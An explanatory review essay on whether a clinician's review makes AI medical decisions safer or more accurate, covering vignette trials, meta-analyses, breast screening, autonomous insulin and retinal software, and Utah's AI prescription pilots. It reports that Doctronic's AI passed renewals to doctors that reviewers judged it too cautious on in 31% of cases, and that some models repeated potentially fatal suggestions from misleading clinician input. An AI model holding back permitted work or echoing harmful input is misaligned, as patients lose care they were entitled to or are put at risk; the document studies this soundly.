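In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

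Part of the 16-point gap between doctors using GPT-4 (76%) and GPT-4 alone (92%) probably comes from how each side used the model, rather than from involving a doctor. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they refined a prompt over several rounds and supplied the whole case. The doctors chose what to type, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. They weren't reviewing the answers that scored 92%, so the trial doesn't meet the "same AI" condition of the removal test.

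Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors what to do next for patients whose cases had no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The confidence interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it ran from 9 points in GPT-4's favour to 7 points in the doctors', so adding a doctor may have raised or lowered the score.

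Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring scheme with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The other 43 gave their own opinion first and scored 82% after seeing the AI's. Their answers before seeing it scored 75% and served as the comparison.

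The abstract reports a score of 90% for GPT-4 alone, which is close to its median. Its mean of 87% is the fairer figure to compare with the doctors' scores, which are also means. The difference between the AI alone and doctors working with it was not statistically significant (P = .20), but that doesn't show they were equal. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers to six cases. It may also be too low, because the AI proposed seven next steps without ranking them and the graders marked only the first three.

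Still, the gap was much smaller than it had been in 2024 on the same cases, and the AI's own score had hardly changed. So much of the earlier shortfall probably came from how doctors consulted the AI.

The nephrology trial also controlled how doctors used the AI, but the gap between doctors with the AI and the AI alone stayed large. Each doctor in the AI group gave a diagnosis, saw GPT-5's suggestions in a fixed format, and could then revise. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. In the 69 responses where the doctor was right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, only 1 answer became wrong. Automation bias did very little damage, and most of the lost accuracy came from doctors not adopting correct suggestions.

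Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested an AI called PULSE on 82 hard endocrinology cases. PULSE put the correct diagnosis first in 57.3% of them. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases, reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. All five improved, but their final scores, between 47.6% and 56.1%, were still below PULSE's. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start. They scored between 45.1% and 62.2%, and a few of them beat PULSE.

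One senior specialist, working without PULSE, was right in 65.9% of the cases. The difference from PULSE was not statistically significant, and one specialist can't represent all specialists. But review is most useful when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI, and Huang and colleagues tested only less experienced doctors as reviewers.

| Trial | AI | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
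|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists who answered first | PULSE | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. In every row, clinicians with AI fall between clinicians without it and the AI alone, though in two of the five rows the gap between clinicians with AI and the AI alone is small enough to be due to chance.

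*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) came closer to real medical questions by adapting 100 cases from requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists and other physicians rated more than 4,000 possible actions for benefit and harm, so a plan lost marks for omitting something important as well as for including something dangerous. In a later update with newer models, 101 American generalists wrote plans for these cases. With GPT-5.4, they scored higher than with conventional resources but lower than the leading models alone.

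Many of the doctors made little use of the AI. When they did consult it, they averaged 1.8 exchanges, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave the doctors to their own plans would have produced plans that outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations. The doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had missed, but lost the benefit by leaving out things it had got right.

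This suggests that a doctor may improve an AI's plan by adding to it, even if letting the same doctor rewrite it freely would make it worse. An add-only rule would leave any dangerous recommendation in place, but omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found across AI systems. A reviewer checking a draft for mistakes can easily miss what was left out.

### When combinations gain and when they lose

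Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They expressed the effects in standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale. Positive numbers mean that the person and the AI together did better than the comparison.

| Comparison for the person and AI together | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
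| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for medicine. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and did better than either alone when the person was.

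Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a set of experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with help, which was worse than the AI alone. Since the AI was equally accurate at both tasks, the difference between 90% and 69% came entirely from how many of its errors people corrected and how many new ones they introduced.

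The results behind these averages varied widely. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (+0.19), but there were too few experiments to rule out zero. Reading a scan as normal or abnormal is like choosing from fixed options, while writing a treatment plan is closer to creating something. That may be one reason doctors with GPT-4 matched the AI alone on management but fell far short of it on diagnosis.

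In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 healthcare studies. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the review also concluded that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This is a weaker result than Vaccaro and colleagues', because a team that does not outperform the AI may still equal it.

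There is little evidence on language models in particular. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies. From two of these, they estimated that doctors with AI were 1.59 times as accurate in diagnosis as doctors without it, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether AI improved accuracy. Some studies also tested the AI alone, and Wang and colleagues say only that clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

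### When the clinician informs the AI

In most of these trials, doctors received information from the AI. Lam and colleagues also tried the reverse in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested five language models, all since superseded, on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, then gave the models lists of possible diagnoses drawn up by resident doctors. Lists pooled from several doctors made the models more likely to include the correct diagnosis and to rank it first. A single doctor's list sometimes improved their results and sometimes worsened them.

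Doctors can therefore improve even a good AI's output. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar finding for groups that combined human and AI diagnoses. The groups did well because people and AI made different errors, so one could often compensate for the other. But contributing a diagnosis to a group, or to the AI's own reasoning, is different from having the power to reject the result. Neither arrangement requires a human in the loop, since a doctor doesn't have to approve the final answer.

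A doctor's input can also make the AI less accurate. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to eight models, some at several settings, for 21 versions in all. They tested each version on the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and separately with reasoning from an imagined doctor who hadn't thought of the correct diagnosis. Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4.

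If these averages carried over to practice, a doctor's input would help overall as long as the doctor's list included the correct diagnosis in more than about a fifth of cases. Most doctors could manage that, but the calculation overstates how much their input would help. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could score simply by repeating it. Doctors are also most likely to have the right idea in the easier cases, where the AI needs the least help.

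The effect of misleading input varied widely between models. It lowered the score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by 29.8 points and made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Expert raters judged some of the misleading doctor's suggestions potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

An AI that has seen the doctor's opinion is a poor check on it. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the AI answered first and 48% when the doctor answered first, although the researchers had told the AI to work independently. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

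### The argument that supervision makes a superior AI worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* opinion piece, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI, at five cognitive tasks. These are taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

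Their first premise is that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at these tasks and is improving quickly. In one study that Medical Economics describes, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. Their second premise is that once an AI is consistently better than people, adding a person makes the results worse. They base this on Vaccaro and colleagues, the 52-study review and chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017.

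They explain the second premise by pointing out that people tend to distrust algorithms, which they say is most true of experts, and that doctors are likely to lose skill as they rely on AI. They conclude that putting people in or on the loop to correct a superior AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

Three of the four have business interests in the area. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care using AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. It also criticizes the journal's press release for calling the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". But Bentegeac and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, also found that doctors with AI did worse than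 the AI alone.

Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that current rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. They also concede that some recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better, including on cases with atypical features, and that language models can behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they exempt radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, so for now their argument does not cover a doctor's sign-off on a chest X-ray.

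The first premise is stronger for written cases than for medicine as a whole. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which pooled 83 studies, found that AI was about as accurate as non-expert doctors and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Emanuel and his colleagues dismiss it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but as epocrates notes, newer models have also replaced GPT-4 and o3, which produced some of the best figures Emanuel and his colleagues cite. Some of their comparisons also put doctors at a disadvantage. In one study, doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Even so, Wu and colleagues' results with current models point the same way as Emanuel's, and the doctors in that study had their usual resources.

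The second premise describes an average, but it is used in the argument almost as a law. A doctor who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its output by overruling it only on strong evidence, such as a fact missing from the record. Wu and colleagues' calculation suggests that doctors have something to add. But the trials show that doctors given a free choice don't overrule the AI that selectively.

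The head of the American Medical Association was among those who disagreed, telling Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco and one of Wu's co-authors, replied in more detail in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He draws on the long effort to measure healthcare quality, which distinguishes processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Better processes have often not led to better outcomes. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

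Ranji's objection weakens the case for autonomous AI, because nearly all of that case rests on scores for process. A marking scheme can also reward an AI for qualities that matter little to patients. In the management trial, wrong answers lost no points, so Goh and colleagues warn that longer answers may have scored higher for their length alone. But the objection doesn't support mandatory review either, since these trials didn't measure whether patients benefit when a doctor makes the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

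### From consulting an AI to supervising one

Emanuel and his colleagues make a claim about doctors who supervise an AI, which means starting with the AI's draft. But the doctors in these trials consulted an AI and wrote the final answer themselves, as the pathologists in the lung trial did.

Having doctors approve an AI's draft could reverse some of the results. In the nephrology trial, the 93 responses that stayed wrong came from doctors who had already committed to a diagnosis and did not adopt GPT-5's correct one. If GPT-5's answer had been the draft, a doctor who approved it unchanged would have been right. But doctors approving drafts might also let more of GPT-5's errors through, so the net effect is as uncertain here as it was for the lung trial. The experiment by Huang and colleagues varied when doctors saw the AI's answer, but doctors had to produce their own diagnosis in both versions,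 so it can't show what happens when they only need to approve one.

Time is another difference. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. A supervisor who had to check every output of a busy system might have far less time per case.

The written cases also contain a lot of human work. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their results as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in their cases. GPT-4 "alone" scored 92% only after somebody had questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what didn't matter. With real patients, an autonomous AI would have to gather this information itself or depend on somebody who could. Bentegeac and colleagues give a similar warning about their result.

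The difficulty of the cases makes the results harder to apply to ordinary care. GPT-5 was wrong on about 23% of the kidney cases and PULSE on about 43% of the endocrine ones. That left doctors many errors to correct, yet they still scored below the AI in the first trial and mostly below it in the second. On routine cases the AI would make fewer errors for doctors to correct, but doctors would also be right more often and would have less reason to reject a correct answer. The trials can't show which change would be larger.

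The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a doctor's final say makes a strong AI more accurate on written cases. To find out whether requiring a doctor's signature improves accuracy, researchers would need to run the removal test on drafts that doctors approve at the speed and workload of an ordinary clinic.

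## What happens in real care, with and without a clinician's review?

Researchers have hardly ever run that test on real patients. They have mostly compared whole workflows, such as breast screening with and without AI, and in a few areas they have studied software that acts without a clinician reviewing each case. Neither kind of study measures the safety function directly, but some come close enough to put limits on it.

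### Care in which a clinician has the last word

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites took place in primary care clinics run by Penda Health, a Nairobi-based company. AI support improved clinicians' records but did not reduce treatment failure. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2026.

In these clinics, the AI checks the clinician's work. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the notes during the visit and shows a yellow or red warning when it finds a likely mistake, and the clinician decides whether to act on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the tool, covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who graded a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Only about 4% of patients in either group later reported that they didn't feel better, so reducing errors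 could not have improved that outcome much.

The comparison group in both studies had no AI, so neither study shows what a clinician's review adds to an AI's work. But the difference between improving records and improving recoveries matters for review too. A doctor who corrects a hundred AI-written plans improves the documents, but the review serves safety only to the extent that those corrections change what happens to patients.

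Breast screening has much larger studies. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a process in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, and the radiologists could see the AI's score and markings. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

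In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the trial's latest results in *The Lancet*. They compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did.

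In MASAI, AI replaced the second radiologist in most cases without any loss the trial could detect. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test removing the first radiologist as well.

The German PRAIM study was not randomised, but it shows in more detail what the radiologists' review achieved. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose whether to read with an AI made by Vara. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and didn't recall more women for further tests. The AI labelled about 148,000 mammograms normal, 57% of those in its group, and radiologists read these as well. They sent roughly 8,000 of them to a consensus conference, which recalled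 about 1,900 women, of whom 20 had cancer.

Those 20 cancers are close to a direct count of what review added to the AI's "normal" verdicts. They make up about 1% of the cancers found in the AI group, or one for every 7,400 films labeled "normal", and about 95 women went back for tests for each one found. People would disagree about whether that is worthwhile. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed aren't counted, but review as it was done didn't help those women either. Radiologists who had never seen the "normal" label might have found more.

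PRAIM's software also checked the radiologists. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. Radiologists accepted only about a quarter of these warnings, but the accepted ones led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about ten times as many as radiologists found among the mammograms the AI had marked normal.

A reviewer may also become less useful over time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using an AI to point out polyps during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without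 it.

This was an observational study, and the mix of patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI to prompt them. Either lost skill or reduced attention would weaken review. If the AI fails to flag a polyp, the doctor has to spot it unaided, and these doctors' unaided detection had fallen by about a fifth. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's misses may make them worse at it by having them use the AI every day.

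### Care in which the software acts alone

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, and early treatment can save their sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI that examines photographs of the retina in a primary care office and gives a result without involving a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 patients. The AI detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without.

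The effect of autonomous AI screening on how many patients get examined may matter more than its accuracy. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during an ordinary diabetes appointment or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of those who got a referral. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

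We can combine the two studies only roughly, because the first tested adults. Out of 100 patients with the disease, the AI would examine all of them and detect about 87, and about 56 of those would reach a specialist. With referral alone, 22 would reach a specialist, so at most 22 cases would be detected. A less accurate examination can therefore protect more people if more people receive it. Human review might preserve most of this benefit if a specialist confirmed the AI's result remotely on the same day, but the trial had no group that tested this.

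No clinician could review every decision in automated insulin delivery, because software adjusts the patient's insulin pump every few minutes, day and night, using glucose readings from a sensor. Much of this software is conventional control engineering that many people wouldn't call AI, but its treatment decisions are consequential. When the FDA extended the use of one such program, Insulet's SmartAdjust, to adults with type 2 diabetes in 2024, the agency relied on a study in which 289 people used the program for 13 weeks. Their blood sugar control improved compared with before the study, and none had a serious adverse event related to the technology.

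A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effect of taking part in a study. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) compared a rival system with a control group. Among 319 adults, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) fell by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and by 0.3 points in people who kept their usual method of taking insulin and wore a glucose sensor.

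An earlier trial automated a slower decision, how to adjust the dose of long-acting insulin. Patients who start this insulin usually need several dose changes before their morning glucose reaches its target, and they may wait weeks for a clinic to make each one. Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, gave half of 32 patients a smart-speaker program that asked for their readings each day and told them what dose to take, following rules a clinician had approved. These patients took a median of 15 days to reach their optimal dose. With standard care, the median was more than 56 days, so at least half of that group had not reached their optimal dose when the eight-week trial ended.

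The trial was very small. A clinician who applied the program's rules every morning would presumably have ordered the same doses. Patients benefited because their doses could be set without waiting for a clinician.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, also adjusts insulin under a clinician's plan. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what the patient should do about high or low readings. The software calculates each dose from that plan, and a conversational agent collects the patient's readings by voice or text. The company may make certain changes without a new application, such as supporting more insulins, but the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same readings under the same plan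 always produce the same dose.

The application contained tests of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely, but no clinical study. The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin program. UpDoc is a good example of how to limit an autonomous system, but its clearance adds no evidence about how patients fare.

### What takes the clinician's place

Clinical judgement still shapes these systems, but clinicians exercise most of it before individual decisions are made. When a clinician sets a maximum insulin dose in UpDoc, that cap limits the harm that any later error can do, even at times when no reviewer would be working, such as a Sunday night.

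A narrow task makes such limits possible. IDx-DR is designed to answer one question about one disease, so researchers could test it on the kinds of patients it would be used on and measure how often it was wrong. Nobody could do that as thoroughly for an AI that handles any complaint from any patient, which is closer to the task in the vignette trials.

Hard cases still go to a person. IDx-DR refers patients to a specialist if their results are abnormal or it can't read their photographs. Only its negative results take effect without a clinician's review. But referral works only for cases that the software identifies as hard. A patient with glaucoma, which IDx-DR doesn't test for, could receive a negative result and wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy. Likewise, an insulin program can't allow for an illness that nobody has entered.

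These systems have a good record partly because companies seek autonomy for tasks on which they expect the software to do well, and regulators grant it on the same basis. Success on those tasks is weak evidence of how well software would do without review on the tasks that still require it.

### Utah's plan to remove review in stages

Utah is trying a different approach, starting an AI under full review and then gradually removing that review. State law allows the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a supporter called the pilot an example of "doctor, not device",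 with automation supporting human judgement.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient first proves their identity and photographs their pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's AI checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Complex or conflicting cases go to a doctor, as does any case where the patient or pharmacist asks for one.

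A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal only after it has reached the pharmacy, so there is no longer a human in the loop. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's plan lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no minimum rate of agreement. The approved drugs, about 190 in all, include apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, so even a renewal that is routine for the doctor can do real damage if it is wrong.

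In one clause, the state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the clinician does not deal directly with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry a doctor's name even though no doctor had reviewed it. Patients keep their ordinary right to sue if the AI harms them.

### The medical board's objection

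After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

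On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to change the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. They warned that without that assessment a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

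The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also said that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data.

That reply addressed the board's worry about April but not about what would come later, because the state was relying on a safeguard it planned to withdraw. The state also assumed that a doctor's approval made the renewals safe. The first stage can show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not whether their approval protects anyone.

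In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The company's own study had compared its AI with doctors on 500 telehealth consultations, but it tested diagnosis rather than decisions about whether a patient should stay on a drug.

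ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Company executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in its first stage and that the state had set up a joint working group with the board. The article also said that 10% of cases would be checked in the second stage. The signed plan instead requires doctors to check every renewal in that stage, although the contract allows the parties to amend the plan in writing.

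### What the agreement rates measure

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

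If these percentages apply to all the requests in each group, 100 requests would turn out roughly like this.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Passed the request to a doctor | Doctor agreed with the caution | 19 |
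| Passed the request to a doctor | Doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, which is a reason for caution. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. The method also favoured a high agreement rate, because a second doctor looked only at cases that the first had questioned. That second look could raise the 97% figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also examined the 66 cases that the first doctors approved, they might have questioned some.

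If we nevertheless treat the second doctor as correct, the first doctor stopped about two mistaken renewals in every 100 requests and held up about four that were fine. That is roughly two mistaken overrides for every correct one, as in the ear study. But a mistaken override here usually means some questions and a delay, while a mistaken renewal could leave somebody on a drug that is harming them. Review at that ratio could easily be worthwhile for a blood thinner and a waste of time for an allergy tablet.

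The two doctors also judged the AI on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and both doctors could agree on the same wrong answer. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examines whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. A family doctor who knows the patient may already have that record open, so the published agreement rate can't show how Doctronic's renewals compare with that doctor's.

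Doctronic's use of the reviews poses a further risk. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since reviewers had found it too cautious. That may be right, but the AI would then be less cautious than the one the doctors had checked, and the figures from the first stage would describe an older version.

### Does a doctor review every acne case?

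By October 2026 the programme had grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names four pilots: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion also handles renewals, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to pass the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots now extend to acne and to physical therapy after childbirth.

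Nolla Health's acne programme goes further than renewals because the AI chooses a patient's first prescription. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The AI scores the acne and picks from eight approved topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in every week and those who don't improve move to a clinician.

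Press accounts disagree about how much doctors review. A summary of WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) says doctors must still review every case, while the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes prescribing "without direct human oversight".

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services described in its proposal and requires it to use the oversight methods set out there. Under the staged plan that KSL and TechSpot describe, doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. In the next stage, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them. TechSpot reports that this stage covers 400 patients, while Nolla's medical adviser told KSL it covers about 500. After that, TechSpot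 reports, a doctor checks at least 10% each month.

Most likely, both claims are partly true. Doctors see every case at the start, but only the first 100 patients have a human in the loop, and review of every case ends after 500 or 600. These numbers come from the press and the company. The contract's general terms support a staged plan but don't confirm the numbers.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm that the AI's prescriptions cause. The state has therefore kept the company liable for prescriptions that no doctor has read, though whether patients would regard that as enough is a separate question.

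### What can be inferred without a randomised reviewer

Most of the randomised trials here compared packages that changed several things at once, so their results don't show whether a hospital that already has such a package should add, keep or drop a doctor's review.

Records of disagreement are more useful for that purpose. Reviewers can directly prevent harm only by changing a patient's care, so the share of cases they change is an upper limit on the share in which their review directly prevented harm. For the mammograms that PRAIM's AI called normal, that limit was 20 cancers in about 148,000 films. For the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, it was 9%, and some of those changes were probably mistakes. More attentive reviewers could raise the limit. The limit also excludes any indirect benefit, for instance if a company designs more cautious software because it knows that doctors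 will see the output.

Such records are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If none of n patients suffers a serious harm, the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. That limit is 1.2% for Doctronic's first 250 patients, 0.24% (about one in 400) for all 1,250 patients in its first two stages, and 3% for Nolla's first 100 patients. A 3% limit may be tolerable for Nolla's acne creams, which the company's chief executive says can do no worse than irritate or dry the skin, but one in 400 is not very reassuring for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. Some harms may also go uncounted, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to report only those it becomes aware of.

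Comparing one stage with the next won't settle the question either, because Doctronic may have retuned its AI between stages, different patients may have signed up, and nobody will know what would have happened to the same patients under the old rules. The state could easily run a better test during the second stage by randomly assigning each patient's renewals to review before or after the pharmacy receives them, with the same AI and doctors in both groups. It could then compare how long patients waited, how many doses they missed and how many were hospitalized.

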